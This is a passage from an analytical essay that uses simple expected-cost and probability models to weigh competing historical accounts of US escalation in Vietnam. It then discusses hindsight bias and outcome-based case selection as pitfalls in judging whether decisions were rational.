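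With *L* = 100 and *c* = 10, he needs a chance of more than 10%. On Schlesinger's reading, *p* seemed close to one, so the step was clearly rational if that belief was reasonable. On Gelb's reading, it could also be rational, because even a pessimist might put the chance above 10%. If a president put the harm of losing Vietnam at 1,000, a chance of just over 1% would be enough.

The formula therefore supports Gelb's view that the argument about optimism was not central. He wrote that leaders calculated the "imagined costs of losing" rather than the real costs of winning. An exaggerated estimate of *L* can justify almost any number of steps.

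Each failure should also have made presidents less confident that the next step would work. Suppose a president starts out thinking two cases equally likely: the enemy is weak and each step has a 50% chance of working, or the enemy will match every step and none will work. The first step then has a 25% chance of success. The chance for the next step falls to about 17% after one failure, 10% after two and under 6% after three. At the costs above, he should stop after two or three failures. On Schlesinger's reading, the early steps can therefore be locally rational, but it is harder to see how presidents could reasonably have expected each new step to be the last one needed after so many others had failed.

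However, the steps may also have made losing more damaging. The New York Times, in its summary of the Pentagon Papers, concluded that Kennedy had turned a limited gamble into a broad commitment, which left Johnson to choose between more war and withdrawal. If earlier steps raise *L* from 100 to 200, a chance of success of just over 5% is enough to justify another step. Each failure then makes success less likely and withdrawal more damaging. Gelb and Betts accept that earlier involvement made it harder to leave, but they think the fear of losing a country to Communism would have led to escalation anyway.

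Ellsberg's presidents were also rational, but they pursued a narrower aim. Suppose a step does 10 units of harm and can't win the war but will postpone defeat until after the election. If the president counts losing Vietnam as 100 units of harm during his own term and only 20 under a successor, he expects 30 units from escalating and 100 from stopping, so he escalates. If five presidents in turn do this and the sixth loses the war, the country has suffered 50 units of harm from the steps as well as 100 from the defeat. Each step was locally rational given the aims of the president who took it, but not as a means to an independent South Vietnam, because he didn't believe it would achieve that.

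On Ellsberg's reading, the war resembles overfishing more than Marta's years at the opera house, because several people each passed a burden on to the next. Only the readings of Schlesinger and Gelb, in which presidents shared the country's aim and hoped to achieve it, let us treat the United States as a single agent that took reasonable steps to an outcome it didn't want overall.

The records partly fit Ellsberg's account. *Lyndon Johnson and Vietnam* describes how officials agreed in the spring of 1964 that the existing policy no longer had a reasonable chance of success, and hoped to delay any escalation until after that year's election, as his first rule would predict. But this doesn't show that they expected the escalation to fail when it came. Gelb and Betts found periods of real optimism, such as 1962 and late 1967, but thought the leaders were pessimistic most of the time. Gelb's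 position seems the most plausible, because it can explain why presidents so often refused what their generals asked for and yet kept going. The documents are much better evidence of what advisers told the presidents than of what the presidents privately believed.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

All these cases are famous because of how they ended. People study Lincoln because the Union won, Honda because it came to dominate a market, and Vietnam because the United States lost. A researcher who chooses cases this way can learn how someone succeeded or failed, but not how often the same approach leads to the same result.

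Suppose 1,000 companies enter foreign markets, half with a detailed plan and half by improvising, and 20% of the planners and 5% of the improvisers succeed. The 25 successful improvisers would provide enough stories like Honda's to fill a book, even though the planners were four times as likely to succeed. To discover this, a researcher would need to find the 475 improvisers that failed, most of which no longer have executives to interview.

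Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge the decisions that led to it. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups how the war had ended, giving each a different ending. People who were told that an outcome had happened thought it had been more likely from the start, even when he asked them to ignore what they had been told. Presidents saw both warnings and reassurances about the Vietnam War, but a historian who knows that it ended in defeat may find the warnings in the files more striking.

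Success can lead people to make the opposite mistake and see a plan behind every step. Padgett and Ansell accuse those who credit Cosimo with a grand design of reading history backwards. The three-level account makes this easy to do, because almost any series of decisions will seem to serve some sufficiently vague goal. A useful precaution is to ask what the agent could have done that would have counted against the interpretation. If Lincoln had let Frémont's proclamation stand, for instance, it would be hard to argue that he was trying to hold the border states.

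Calling an outcome globally unwanted also requires showing that the agent could have taken a better series of steps. This is difficult even for Vietnam. Gelb reminded Schlesinger that he himself had written in the 1960s that a sudden withdrawal would have "ominous reverberations throughout Asia". Saigon fell in 1975, and Communists also took power in Cambodia and Laos, but not in most of the other countries that American leaders had feared for. This suggests that presidents had overestimated the damage losing would do, but it doesn't prove that losing in 1965 would have done equally little damage.

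Researchers can reduce these problems by comparing decisions that people made in similar situations, whatever the outcome. For example, when the French were losing their war in Vietnam in 1954, Eisenhower considered American military intervention and rejected it. Johnson faced the collapse of another ally there in 1965 and intervened. The two situations differed in many ways, partly because the United States had by then spent eleven years making promises to Saigon. But both presidents feared the spread of Communism and had advisers who urged them to use force, so neither factor is enough on its own to explain why Johnson went to war.
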